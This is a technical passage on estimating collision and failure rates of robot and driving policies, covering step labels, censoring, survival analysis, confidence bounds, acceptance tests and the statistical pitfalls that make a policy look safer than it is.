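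An at-fault label can also make a safety measure look better than it is. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a driving system with and without automatic braking. Without it, the car had an at-fault collision, meaning an impact at the front or side, in 35 scenes. With braking, nine of those scenes still had an at-fault collision. In another 11, a vehicle hit the car from behind. The car left the road or its permitted corridor in four and made too little progress in two. The remaining nine reached the full score. Judged by the at-fault label alone, braking solved 26 of the 35 scenes, but 11 of those 26 still ended in a crash. It is therefore better to label every contact and store fault as a separate field.

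### Runs that look safer than they are

A policy can lower its collision rate by ending its episodes early or by never attempting the difficult part. Suppose a new version of the wheeled robot stops in front of half of the doorways until time runs out. Its crash rate falls from 0.595% to 0.345%, although it still hits the frame in 10% of the doorways it enters. Another kind of failure can also lower the collision rate by ending the run. The scoring in the emergency-braking report stops at the first collision or departure from the road, so if a car leaves the road after three seconds, a collision at eight seconds isn't counted. Statisticians call such endings competing events. Reports should therefore give the share of completed runs alongside the collision rate. GS and colleagues include completion in the label itself. Their failure measure requires the policy to complete the task without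 ending early and to stay within a budget of accumulated safety costs.

The opposite problem arises when an episode continues after a contact. If a robot scrapes the wall and then reaches its goal, a label based only on the goal records a success. Such labels can hide a lot of contact. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published systems on simulated indoor navigation and found collisions in 38.5% to 56.8% of the successful episodes. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark for household robots, has a separate label for runs in which the robot completes the task and afterwards exceeds a collision limit.

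*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of tasks in which the robot reaches its goal, the share in which it does so without a collision, and the ratio of the second to the first. The ratio distinguishes a robot that gets lost in 40% of its runs from one that always arrives but hits something on the way in 40% of them. Both have a collision-free success rate of 60%, but the ratio is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The ratio leaves out unsuccessful runs, though, so it is also 1 for a robot that crashes in 40% of its runs and never reaches the goal after a crash. A safety analysis therefore also needs the share of all runs with a collision.

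Counting collisions gives a different result from counting episodes with a collision. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 1.63 collisions with vehicles per kilometre on one set of simulated routes and 1.21 on another. It also finds that driving systems often commit further infractions after a collision because they fail to recover, so one mistake can produce several entries in the log. A failure probability therefore counts only the first collision in each episode.

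### Labels for single steps

A failure predictor needs a label for each step. Let $K_t$ be the number of steps from step $t$ to the first collision, with $K_t = \infty$ if the episode has no collision after $t$. If the robot crashes on its 50th action, $K_t$ is 50 at the start and 1 just before the crash. The table compares four labels for this episode. The last column gives their averages over all 2 million steps in the robot's log.

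| Label | Formula | At the start | 20 steps before the crash | Last step | Average over the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode outcome | $\mathbf{1}\{K_t < \infty\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15% |
| Collision within $H = 20$ steps | $\mathbf{1}\{K_t \le H\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.06% |
| Time to collision | $K_t$ | 50 | 20 | 1 | No value for safe episodes |
| Discounted failure, $\gamma = 0.95$ | $\gamma^{K_t-1}$ | 0.08 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.055% |

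Copying the episode's outcome to each of its steps gives labels with the right average, even though the robot may have been perfectly safe 50 steps before it crashed. Among all visits to a state $s$, the share with label 1 approaches $V^\pi(s)$, the failure probability from that state. If a state is harmless, most episodes that pass through it will end safely and give it the label 0. The method assumes that every episode ran to its proper end under the same policy. The labels are noisy, since a single early mistake in the doorway gives 50 steps a positive label.

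In *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp (2019) studied an agent that had to pass another moving agent. They trained a network on windows of eight observations, each labeled with the outcome of its whole episode. The network helped choose the agent's actions, and they retrained it after every ten episodes, so older labels in their data describe earlier versions of the controller.

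The label "collision within $H$ steps" marks the part of the episode in which a warning is most useful. In the robot's log, about 60 crashes with 20 positive steps each give about 1,200 positive steps out of 2 million, or 0.06%. The same crashes end 0.6% of the episodes, so the step rate and the episode rate are not interchangeable.

The choice of $H$ depends on how long the robot needs to react. If a step takes 0.1 seconds, $H = 20$ gives two seconds of warning. With $H = 5$ the warning may come too late to brake, and with $H = 50$ the label is the same as the episode outcome for this robot. With $H = 20$, a state 21 steps before a crash gets the same label as a state with no crash ahead, on the assumption that a later warning will be early enough.

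Time to collision keeps more information, because an engineer who has stored $K_t$ can produce the labels for any $H$ later. But $K_t$ is undefined for safe episodes, which make up more than 99% of the log. Filling the gap with 200, the episode length, would train a predictor to forecast a crash around step 200. Leaving out the safe episodes would be worse, because a predictor trained only on crashes learns when a crash will happen assuming that one will, so it predicts a crash everywhere.

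Discounting avoids both the missing values and the sharp cut-off at $H$. The discounted failure value is

$$V^\pi_\gamma(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{K_t-1} \mid s_t = s\big], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where a run without a collision contributes zero. This is also a probability. Suppose we draw a random horizon $R$ with $\Pr(R = h) = (1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$. The chance that $R$ is at least $K_t$ is $\gamma^{K_t-1}$, so $V^\pi_\gamma(s)$ is the chance of a collision within a random number of steps whose average is $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.95$ the average is 20. The value is easy to misread, however. A prediction of 0.38 could mean a certain crash in 20 steps or a 38% chance of one at the next step, and these call for different reactions.

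### Near misses as substitutes

When a log has few or no collisions, engineers often label near misses instead. They usually use a forecast that is also called time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. This forecast assumes that the closing speed stays constant, whereas $K_t$ is based on what actually happened.

Wulfe and colleagues' recordings of real traffic on US Highway 101 had no collisions, so they needed a substitute to test on. They labelled a 20-second sample as positive if a vehicle's forecast time to collision fell below three seconds, which happened in about 5% of samples. They note that such substitutes assume that near misses correlate well with collisions and capture many of the ways collisions happen. Both assumptions can fail for time to collision. A robot that drives straight at a wall at 1 metre per second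 and reliably turns away 1.5 metres before it reaches a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, but is in no danger. If it then passes parallel to a door frame with one centimetre to spare, its time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing.

Bae and colleagues use a measure that captures this second case. They divide the robot's speed by its distance from the obstacle, then take the average and maximum over the moments when the robot is within 1.25 metres of it. If the robot heads straight for a stationary obstacle, this ratio is the inverse of the forecast time to collision. Unlike the forecast, it stays high whenever the robot passes close by at speed, whatever its direction. Their benchmark also sorts obstacles by how much caution they need, from people and pets through fragile objects to robust ones, since a clearance that is fine for a cardboard box may be too small for a baby.

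To get from near misses to a failure rate, one needs a conversion factor. If every collision begins with a near miss, then

$$p = \Pr(\text{near miss}) \times \Pr(\text{collision} \mid \text{near miss}).$$

Suppose the robot has a near miss in 6% of its episodes and one in ten of these leads to a crash, so $p$ is 0.6%. A new checkpoint halves the near misses to 3%. If it has eliminated only harmless ones, one in five of the remaining near misses leads to a crash, and $p$ is still 0.6%. The conversion factor from near misses to crashes is specific to one policy, and measuring it again requires observing collisions, which near misses were meant to replace.

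### Unknown labels before the time limit

A time limit can leave the label of a step unknown. Suppose $H = 20$ and the wheeled robot is still driving when the simulator stops at step 200. The log covers all 20 steps after observation 180 and contains no collision, so that observation's label is known. For observation 190, the log covers only the next ten steps. The robot might have crashed at step 205, which would make the correct label 1. The labels of the last 20 observations, 181 to 200, are therefore unknown, or "censored" in statistical terms.

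Whether an episode without a collision is censored depends on what is being predicted. The failure probability $p$ refers to a collision before the time limit, so an episode that reaches step 200 without one is a known negative. But a deployed robot may keep driving after 200 steps, and a predictor that must also warn of a crash at step 205 has to treat the same episode as censored. An episode that reaches the goal can be labeled safe if the robot parks there, but if the robot immediately receives another task, its future is as unknown as at a time limit.

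The easiest treatment is to call the unknown labels safe, but this biases the risk estimate downwards. Suppose 1,000 observations look alike to the robot. The log covers the next 20 steps for 500 of them and only the next ten for the other 500. Each group has ten collisions in the first ten steps, and the fully covered group has another ten in the ten steps after that. The true risk over 20 steps is therefore 20 out of 500, or 4%, but calling the unknown labels safe gives 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

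| Treatment of the unknown labels | Calculation | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Call them safe | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Drop only the observations with an unknown label | 30 / 510 | 5.9% |
| Drop every observation too close to the limit | 20 / 500 | 4.0% |
| Survival analysis | 1 − (980 / 1,000) × (480 / 490) | 4.0% |

Dropping the unknown labels in the second row biases the data. Close to the limit, only a collision can make a label known, so this removes the safe runs and keeps the crashes. The script has to drop observations by their position instead. With $H = 20$ and a limit of 200, it removes everything after observation 180 from every episode, including those that crashed at step 195.

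If the chance of a collision is small and the same at every step, treating unknown labels as safe underestimates the average risk by a fraction of about $H/(2L)$, where $L$ is the time limit. With $L = 200$, that is 5% for $H = 20$ and 25% for $H = 100$. The error is much larger towards the end of an episode. For $H = 20$, the estimated risk at the last action is a twentieth of the true risk. A predictor can then learn that rooms are safe near the goal because the log usually stops there. The error is almost zero for the robot in the example, since it crashes around step 50. For a robot with many late crashes, the error would be much larger than the formula suggests.

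Dropping observations is simple, but it discards about a tenth of the robot's log with $H = 20$ and half of it with $H = 100$, and it removes the late parts of the episodes entirely. Running the simulator for another $H$ steps keeps these observations. For the robot with $H = 20$, this means running 220 steps instead of 200 and labeling only the first 200, which takes about 10% more simulation. If the log holds complete states, engineers can do this afterwards by restarting only the episodes that were still running at the limit. The policy must not react to the old limit, though. If its observations include the remaining time, it may behave differently once that time has passed.

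Extending the run also helps with robots that get stuck. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 episodes ended with the robot waiting in front of a doorway. If all 100 robots eventually drove in and 10% hit the frame, the ten extra crashes would raise the crash rate from 0.6% to 0.7%.

Survival analysis uses the incomplete runs for as long as they lasted. It estimates a hazard, the chance of a collision at step $k$ given that none has happened before:

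$$h(k \mid s) = \Pr(K = k \mid K \ge k,\ s).$$

The chance of getting through $H$ steps is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

$$\Pr(K > H \mid s) = \prod_{k=1}^{H} \big(1 - h(k \mid s)\big).$$

In the table, 980 of 1,000 runs survive the first ten steps. Of the 490 runs still in the log after that, 480 survive the next ten. Multiplying the two shares gives a survival rate of 96% over the twenty steps, or a 4% risk.

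A neural network can learn the hazard from both kinds of run. Training maximises the sum of the following terms:

$$\text{collision after } K \text{ steps:}\quad \log h(K \mid s) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log\big(1 - h(k \mid s)\big)$$

$$\text{cut off after } c \text{ steps:}\quad \sum_{k=1}^{c} \log\big(1 - h(k \mid s)\big)$$

A run that stops after ten steps counts as evidence of only ten safe steps. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) train policies with these formulas in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, but their event is reaching a goal. Replacing the goal with a collision turns the method into a failure predictor. They also reuse data from earlier versions of the policy, although they note that the hazard is formally defined for the policy that collected the data.

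Survival analysis assumes that, among runs in similar states, those that were cut off had the same risk as those that continued. This usually holds when runs end at a fixed time limit, but not when an engineer stops the robot whenever it heads for the door frame, because the interrupted runs were the most dangerous ones. It also fails in the simulator of Wang and colleagues, which ends an episode when the car strays too far from the recorded path. In such cases the analyst can restart the run from its last stored state and let it finish, if the simulator allows it, or count the interruption as a separate kind of failure.

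### Survival mass

A related error arises in training methods that learn only from what happened before a failure. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies it in contrastive reinforcement learning, which teaches a policy to reach goals by treating later states of a run as examples of goals reachable from earlier ones. A state $h$ steps ahead has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$, so nearer states count more. If the robot falls after $L$ more valid steps, the weights of those steps add up to only $1-\gamma^L$, but the usual method scales them up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 10$, the true total is about 0.096, so a run that ends in a fall after ten steps gets the same total weight as one that lasts a thousand, about ten times what it should.

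The missing quantity is what Li and colleagues call the survival mass:

$$Z^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}\, \Pr(K > h \mid s, a).$$

$Z^\pi$ is the chance that the robot is still running after a random horizon, so $1 - Z^\pi$ is the discounted failure value from above for a given first action. To correct the error, the method weights each training example by its $1-\gamma^L$ and adds $\log Z^\pi$ to the score by which the policy chooses actions. A small network learns $Z^\pi$ from labels of 0 and 1. To label each step, the method draws a random horizon and checks whether the robot had failed by then.

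In all 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks, the corrected method survived longer on average and spent more time at the goal. For a humanoid walking to a goal, time at the goal rose from 22 to 266 steps out of 1,000. In a separate test with smaller networks, adding $\log Z^\pi$ alone produced nearly all of the improvement on this task. The share of episodes that reached the goal at least once fell in five of the 12 tasks, so the policies partly gave up reaching the goal in exchange for safety.

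These results show that survival mass is useful for training a policy, which is an easier test than estimating risk accurately. Li and colleagues found that the predicted mass and the measured survival time rose together during training, but a prediction can follow a trend and still be too high throughout. Comparing the learned value with the share of runs that survive checks accuracy more directly. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates both for a simulated muscle-driven body, where about 69% of evaluation runs survived.

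The correction handles failures but not the time limit. If the random horizon extends past the end of a run that had no failure, the method labels the step as survived. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest the censoring correction from survival analysis as future work. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about a tenth of the random horizons extend past the limit in a full episode of 1,000 steps, and 43% would in the wheeled robot's 200-step episodes. Anyone who uses the method for short episodes should therefore add the censoring correction first.

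### Repeated simulation from one state

All the labels so far come from a single continuation of each state. A simulator can also restart from the same state many times and record the share of runs that end in a collision. In 2018 Wulfe and colleagues used this to label highway scenes:

$$\hat{y}(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} Y(\tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th run from scene $s$ and $Y$ is 1 if it contains a collision of the kind under study. In one analysis they simulated 70,000 vehicle trajectories 100 times each. It showed that the driver's characteristics, such as aggressiveness, become more informative about rear-end collisions the further ahead one looks.

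For their main simulated dataset, they placed 70 vehicles on a circular track and let the traffic run for 600 steps to reach a random arrangement. They then ran 100 simulations from that arrangement, each lasting 200 steps, or 20 seconds. Each vehicle's label was the share of runs in which it collided between the tenth and the twentieth second. They converted each training label back to a single zero or one to imitate real data, but kept the shares in the validation set for more precise evaluation. The 70 vehicles shared a scene, so their labels were not independent.

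A collision before the tenth second fell outside the time window, so the run ended with a label of 0. When Wulfe and colleagues used an algorithm to search for dangerous scenes, it made the driver under study more attentive and less aggressive at the start, because this prevented early crashes and left more runs that could crash in the window. A predictor trained on such labels can rate a car that is about to crash as low-risk.

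The number of repeats worth running depends on the risk. The standard error of $\hat{y}$ is $\sqrt{V^\pi(s)(1-V^\pi(s))/n}$. At the start of a doorway episode, where the wheeled robot's risk is 10%, 100 runs give an error of 3 percentage points. In an open room with a risk of 0.1%, 90% of batches of 100 runs contain no crash, and the label is 0. For training, it is usually better to use the same computing time to run once from each of many states, since the predictor can average over similar states. Repeats are most useful for a small set of states used to check the predictor. Each run needs fresh random numbers. If nothing in the simulator or the policy is random, all 100 runs will be identical.

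*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) uses copies of one moment for a different purpose. It took 700 scenes of one car following another, copied each several times, and made the lead car brake in the copies, 4,200 in all. The results show what would happen if the lead car braked, but they don't give the probability of a collision, because the experimenters decided how often and how hard it braked. Their first attempt produced no contacts because the standard model of the following driver keeps a very large gap. Wulfe and colleagues had avoided this problem by giving their simulated drivers a reaction delay and moments of distraction. The 2026 study varied the drivers from timid to aggressive and recorded the smallest gap in each copy as well as the contacts.

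### Labels for planned actions

Some predictors estimate the risk of a planned sequence of actions instead of the risk under a policy. Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues built one for a small flying robot in *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (2022). In the simulator, the robot drew a random speed and steering angle, flew the whole sequence, then repeated this until it hit something or ran out of time. Each data point held a depth image, the robot's estimated motion, the next $H$ actions, and $H$ labels, one for each future step.

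If the robot crashed partway through a sequence, Nguyen and colleagues set all the remaining labels to 1. They then added copies of each such data point, with random actions in place of those after the crash, until data points with and without a collision were almost equally common. The labels stay correct because no later action can undo the collision, and the network learns to ignore those actions. Including mirror images of the scenes, the dataset had about 1.5 million points.

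On the validation data, the network had a precision of 98.3% (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a recall of 97.4% (the share of collisions it caught). Both figures depend on the artificial balance between collision and safe labels. Together with the reported accuracy of 98.15%, they imply that the network raised a false alarm for about 1.3% of the safe labels. If only one label in a hundred were a collision and the error rates stayed the same, more than half of its alarms would be false.

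Random flights cover many situations that a good planner would avoid, which is useful for a network that has to compare good and bad plans. But the labels don't measure how often the finished robot crashes. Its planner carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence and then plans again, so it may steer away from a collision that the network correctly predicted for the full sequence. Some more recent predictors, such as Robertshaw and colleagues', learn from runs of the trained policy instead. The survival models of 2026 keep one output per future step but treat the steps after a collision differently. Nguyen and colleagues' labels stay at 1 after a crash, whereas a hazard model leaves those steps out because it estimates the risk at each step only from runs that have not yet crashed.

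## Estimating the failure rate from plain rollouts

Once every episode has a label, the simplest estimate of the failure probability is the share of episodes that failed. If $k$ of $N$ independent episodes end in a crash, this Monte Carlo estimate and its typical error are

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}}.$$

For the wheeled robot, 60 crashes in 10,000 episodes give an estimated failure rate of 0.6%, with a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. When crashes are rare, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of crashes observed. It is 13% for 60 crashes, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100 crashes, or about 17,000 episodes.

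The estimate is unbiased if the engineers fix $N$ in advance, draw each episode independently from the scenario distribution, and count every episode, including the slow ones that parallel collection tends to drop.

### An upper bound for small counts

The standard error is least useful when crashes are rare. If no crashes occur, the formula gives an error of zero, even though the robot could still crash. GS and colleagues avoid intervals based on the standard error because such intervals contain the true rate less often than they should when it is close to 0 or 1. They instead use the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

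If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer crashes in $N$ episodes is

$$\Pr(X \le k;\, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j} p^j (1-p)^{N-j}.$$

This chance falls as $p$ rises. The upper bound $p_U$ is the value of $p$ at which it reaches a small number $\delta$, such as 5%. At any higher crash rate, so few crashes would be even less likely than that. The Beta distribution gives the solution directly:

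$$p_U = \mathcal{B}_{1-\delta}(k+1,\; N-k),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the quantile function. In Python this is `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(1 - delta, k + 1, N - k)`. For 60 crashes in 10,000 episodes, the 95% upper bound is 0.74%.

The bound falls below the true rate only when $k$ is so low that $\Pr(X \le k; p)$ is less than $\delta$. Counts that low have a total probability below $\delta$, so the bound is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated collections. This holds for any $N$ and $p$, without approximation. The 95% describes the method, so any single bound may still be wrong.

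With no crashes, the sum has only one term, $(1-p_U)^N = \delta$, and therefore

$$p_U = 1 - \delta^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

If $N$ episodes contain no crashes, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is about $3/N$, or 1% for 300 episodes. But a robot that sometimes crashes can still have a clean run of this length. The robot's true crash rate is 0.595%, or one room in 168, so it should crash about 1.8 times in 300 episodes. The chance of no crash is $0.99405^{300} = 0.17$, so about one team in six would see none.

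The number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. For a humanoid that fails once in 110,000 episodes (discussed in the section on collecting more failures), it would take about 330,000 episodes without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than that.

### Acceptance tests

GS and colleagues turn the bound into an acceptance test called CORE-RL (October 2026), for buyers who can run a vendor's policy but can't inspect it. The buyer sets a maximum failure rate and accepts the policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate doesn't exceed that maximum. With a limit of 5% and 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough, since $1 - 0.1^{1/45} = 4.99\%$.

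A good policy can easily fail such a short test. The first three columns of the table come from CORE-RL. The last column gives the chance that a policy with a true failure rate of 2.5%, half the limit, would pass.

| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Highest observed rate that passes | Chance that a 2.5% policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% | 32% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% | 42% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% | 69% |
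| 20 | 538 | 3.7% | 97% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% | Over 99.9% |

All five tests protect the buyer equally well against a policy that fails in more than 5% of episodes. The longer tests mainly protect the vendor, or a buyer who doesn't want to reject a policy that is good enough.

CORE-RL counts an episode as a failure if the policy fails its task or exceeds a safety budget, and results from one simulated car show why it combines the two. In 10,000 episodes, the car failed its task in 1.64% and exceeded the safety budget in 3.00%. The upper bounds on these rates were 1.95% and 3.41%, so the policy would have passed the test on either measure alone. But 4.60% of episodes had at least one of the two failures, with an upper bound of 5.10%, so the policy failed the test.

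The rejection also depended on how many conditions the evaluators tested. GS and colleagues ran each policy under nine combinations of sensor and motor noise and wanted 90% confidence in all nine bounds together, so they divided the allowed 10% error by nine (the Bonferroni correction). A single 90% bound on the same count would have been about 4.9%, and the car would have passed. The correction is appropriate if the buyer will rely on the bounds for all nine conditions, but unnecessary if the buyer decided beforehand that only the noise-free setting matters.

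A passing result applies to one saved policy. GS and colleagues trained one policy with each method, from a single random seed, so their bounds don't show how often another training run with the same method would produce an acceptable policy.

### Trial counts in robot research

Published robot evaluations are often much smaller than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which reported experiments on a real robot. Nineteen of these did not give the number of trials. Among the 39 that gave a number for each condition, the most common was 10 and the median was 15. Another 24 gave only a total over all conditions, from 12 to 750. Abuelsamen treats the counts as minimums because the review may have missed some figures.

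The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26% after 10 successes in 10 trials and 18% after 15 in 15. Such results can show that a new method works at all, but they contain almost no information about rare accidents.

Simulation makes it practical to run more episodes, though not all benchmarks do. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-arm policies on 120 simulated tasks with ten episodes each. It reports a 95% interval for a single task of about ±30 percentage points near a success rate of 50% and ±19 near 90%. For claims about individual tasks, it recommends at least 100 episodes, which narrows the intervals to about ±10 and ±6 points.

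The figure of ±19 comes from the usual approximation, which is a poor choice near the ends of the scale. For nine successes in ten, it would put the upper limit at 109%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 55.5% to 99.7%.

### Repeated layouts

Suppose designing rooms is slow, so the engineers make only 100 layouts and run the robot 100 times in each. The 10,000 episodes are not independent, because runs in the same room share its difficulty. On average, five of the 100 layouts would have a doorway, but by chance there may be two, which would give a crash rate of about 0.3%, or eight, which would give about 0.9%. Running the robot more times in the same rooms can't correct this error.

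The correlation between two runs in the same layout is the share of the total variance that lies between layouts. Let $q$ be the crash chance in a randomly drawn layout, 0.1% for open rooms and 10% for doorways. Then

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.000466}{0.00591} = 0.079.$$

With $m$ runs per layout, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

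$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

The design effect is about 8.8, so the 10,000 episodes are equivalent to about 1,140 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.23 percentage points instead of 0.08. Even an unlimited number of runs in these 100 rooms would be equivalent to at most $100/r$, or about 1,270, independent episodes. The calculation assumes that all doorways are equally dangerous. If some are more dangerous than others, the correlation is higher and the effective sample is smaller.

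A record with no crashes is also weaker evidence of safety when episodes share layouts. The robot would finish 300 independent episodes without a crash 17% of the time, but it would finish ten layouts run 30 times each without a crash 45% of the time, because there is a good chance that none of the ten rooms has a doorway.

The best remedy is to draw a new layout for every episode. If that is impractical, the engineers should calculate a crash rate for each layout and estimate the error from the spread of those 100 rates. They can also resample whole layouts with replacement, recalculate the overall rate many times, and use the spread of the results. Neither method works if there are no crashes, since all the rates are then zero. In that case, a cautious analyst can count each layout as one observation. With 100 crash-free layouts, this gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that a new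 layout produces at least one crash in 100 runs. The same bound applies to a single run, since a crash in one run cannot be more likely than at least one crash in 100.

If nothing after the start is random, repeated runs of a layout are identical, so $r = 1$ and 100 runs give no more information than one.

Repeated conditions are a problem when the estimate is meant to apply beyond the conditions tested. Yang and colleagues' best policy succeeded in 28.0% of its 1,200 episodes, which covered 120 tasks. For those tasks, the margin of error is at most ±2.5 points. For household tasks in general, the margin is wider because episodes of the same task are correlated, like episodes that share a layout. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 within tasks, the 1,200 episodes would be worth about 220 independent ones, and the margin would be ±6 points.

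The same reasoning applies within episodes. The robot's log has about 1,200 steps labelled "collision within 20 steps", but they come from only 60 crashes. Treating the steps as independent gives a relative error of 3%, but the true figure is 13%.

### Stopping early

Engineers may be tempted to run the robot until it crashes and then report one crash in $N$ episodes. The average of this estimate is

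$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,(1-p)^{n-1}p = \frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

For the robot this is about 3.1%, five times the true rate. The median estimate is lower, at about 0.9%, because half of all such runs crash within 117 episodes. Most of the bias comes from the roughly 6% of runs in which the robot crashes within ten episodes, which gives an estimate of 10% or more.

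The simplest remedy is to set the number of episodes beforehand and continue after a crash. The engineers can also decide beforehand to stop at the $r$-th crash, with $r$ at least 2, and report $(r-1)/(N-1)$, which is unbiased. With $r = 20$, the robot would need about 3,400 episodes on average, and the relative error would be about 24%. If a run has already stopped at its first crash, the $N-1$ clean episodes before it still give a 95% upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/(N-1)}$, which is valid even though the crash determined when the run ended.

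Stopping data collection once the results look good makes the robot seem safer than it is. Suppose the engineers want 300 clean episodes in a row and restart the count after every crash because they assume something unusual caused it. They will eventually succeed. With a crash rate of 0.595%, this takes about 840 episodes on average, including five crashes that they don't report.

Checking the results repeatedly has a similar effect, even if nobody hides a crash. GS and colleagues suggest starting with a small number of episodes and adding more only while the policy can still pass. This saves computing time, but the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the sample size didn't depend on the results. Suppose a buyer checks after 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes, the numbers GS and colleagues list for zero to three failures. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of episodes will pass one of the four checks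 about 20% of the time, twice the 10% the test is supposed to allow.

If there are only a few planned checks, dividing the allowed error among them solves the problem. Four checks at 2.5% each give a total of at most 10%. For engineers who want to look after every episode, there are sequential tests, which remain valid whenever they stop. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one in the 1940s. To show that the crash rate is below $p_0$, the engineers choose a lower rate $p_1$ in advance and calculate, after $n$ episodes with $k$ crashes,

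$$E_n = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The score $E_n$ starts at 1, rises a little with each clean episode and drops with each crash. They accept the policy as soon as the score reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for 95% confidence. If the true rate is $p_0$ or higher, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or losing game, which doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many episodes they run.

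With $p_0 = 1\%$ and $p_1 = 0.5\%$, each clean episode raises the score by about 0.5% and each crash halves it. A robot that never crashes passes after 595 episodes, and every crash adds about 138 more. The wheeled robot would need around 3,400 on average. The zero-failure test needs only 299 clean episodes for the same claim, but the wheeled robot fails it five times out of six. The zero-failure test is the special case $p_1 = 0$, in which a single crash permanently sets the score to zero.

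The choice of $p_1$ affects how long the test takes but not its error rate. If $p_1$ is far below the robot's true rate, the score tends to fall and a satisfactory robot may never pass. The engineers should therefore set a maximum number of episodes, after which they stop without accepting the policy.

### The best of ten checkpoints

In the earlier example of ten equally good checkpoints with 1,000 episodes each, the selected checkpoint's crash count understated its true crash rate by more than half. Using an upper bound instead of the raw count does not solve the problem. The 95% bound lies below the true rate whenever a checkpoint has zero or one crashes. The chance of this is 1.8% for a given checkpoint but about 16% for the best of ten.

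Running new episodes with the winner removes this bias only if they use new seeds and the engineers don't go back to the runner-up when they dislike the result. If there is no time for new episodes, they can calculate a 99.5% upper bound for each of the ten checkpoints, which keeps the total chance of error within 5% whichever one they choose. For a winner with two crashes in 1,000 episodes, this raises the upper bound on the crash rate from 0.63% to 0.92%.

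The same problem arises when a team tries several versions of the simulator, the time limit or the definition of a crash and then reports the lowest failure rate. A new sample helps only if the team settles these choices before collecting it.

### Rates per episode, step and kilometre

A crash rate also needs a unit. Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second and each step takes 0.1 seconds. The 10,000 episodes then contain about 1.99 million steps and 199 kilometres of driving, and the same 60 or so crashes give three different rates:

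| Unit | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| Per episode | 0.595% |
| Per step | 0.0030% |
| Per kilometre | 0.30 |

Comparing two policies' failure rates can mislead even when both are in the same unit. If a new checkpoint drives at half the speed of the old one but hits the door frame just as often per room crossing, its crash rate per step halves, although each crossing is no safer. If another checkpoint wanders and covers twice the distance per crossing with the same number of crashes, its rate per kilometre also halves.

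Converting between per-step and per-episode failure rates usually assumes that the risk is the same at every step. At 0.0030% per step, an episode of 1,000 steps should end in a crash 2.9% of the time. But if the longer episode still has at most one doorway, followed by a long stretch of open floor, the true crash rate may be barely above 0.6%.

Another error comes from calculating crashes per step for each episode and then averaging over the episodes. The crashed episodes are short, so each crash counts as one in 50 steps, and the result is 0.012% per step, four times too high. The correct rate is total crashes divided by total steps.

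Analysts should choose a unit for the failure rate that matches the decision, and do so before looking at the results. A customer who wants to know how often the robot will fail to cross a room needs the rate per episode, while an insurer may need the rate per kilometre. The report should also give total episodes, steps and distance so that readers can convert the rate. Whatever the unit, analysts should estimate the uncertainty from the variation between episodes, because episodes are the independent draws.

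Episode length matters even when all the results use the same unit. Abuelsamen found one paper that counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, and another that required only half a second in simulation. The hand has much less time to drop the object in the second test.

### Sampling error in on-policy data

Even if the engineers have avoided all these mistakes, their sample will differ by chance from the policy's long-run behaviour. Zhong and colleagues ask whether the next episodes could partly make up for this difference.

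Their example has a single decision with two possible actions. The first earns 2 and the second earns 4. The policy chooses each half the time, so its true average is 3. After three draws, the data happen to contain the first action twice and the second once. If the policy makes the fourth choice as usual, the expected final average is

$$\frac{2+2+4+3}{4} = 2.75.$$

If the experimenter deliberately takes the second action instead, the average is $(2+2+4+4)/4 = 3$, which is exactly right. The fourth draw is off-policy, but the complete dataset matches the policy better than it would, on average, if that draw were on-policy.

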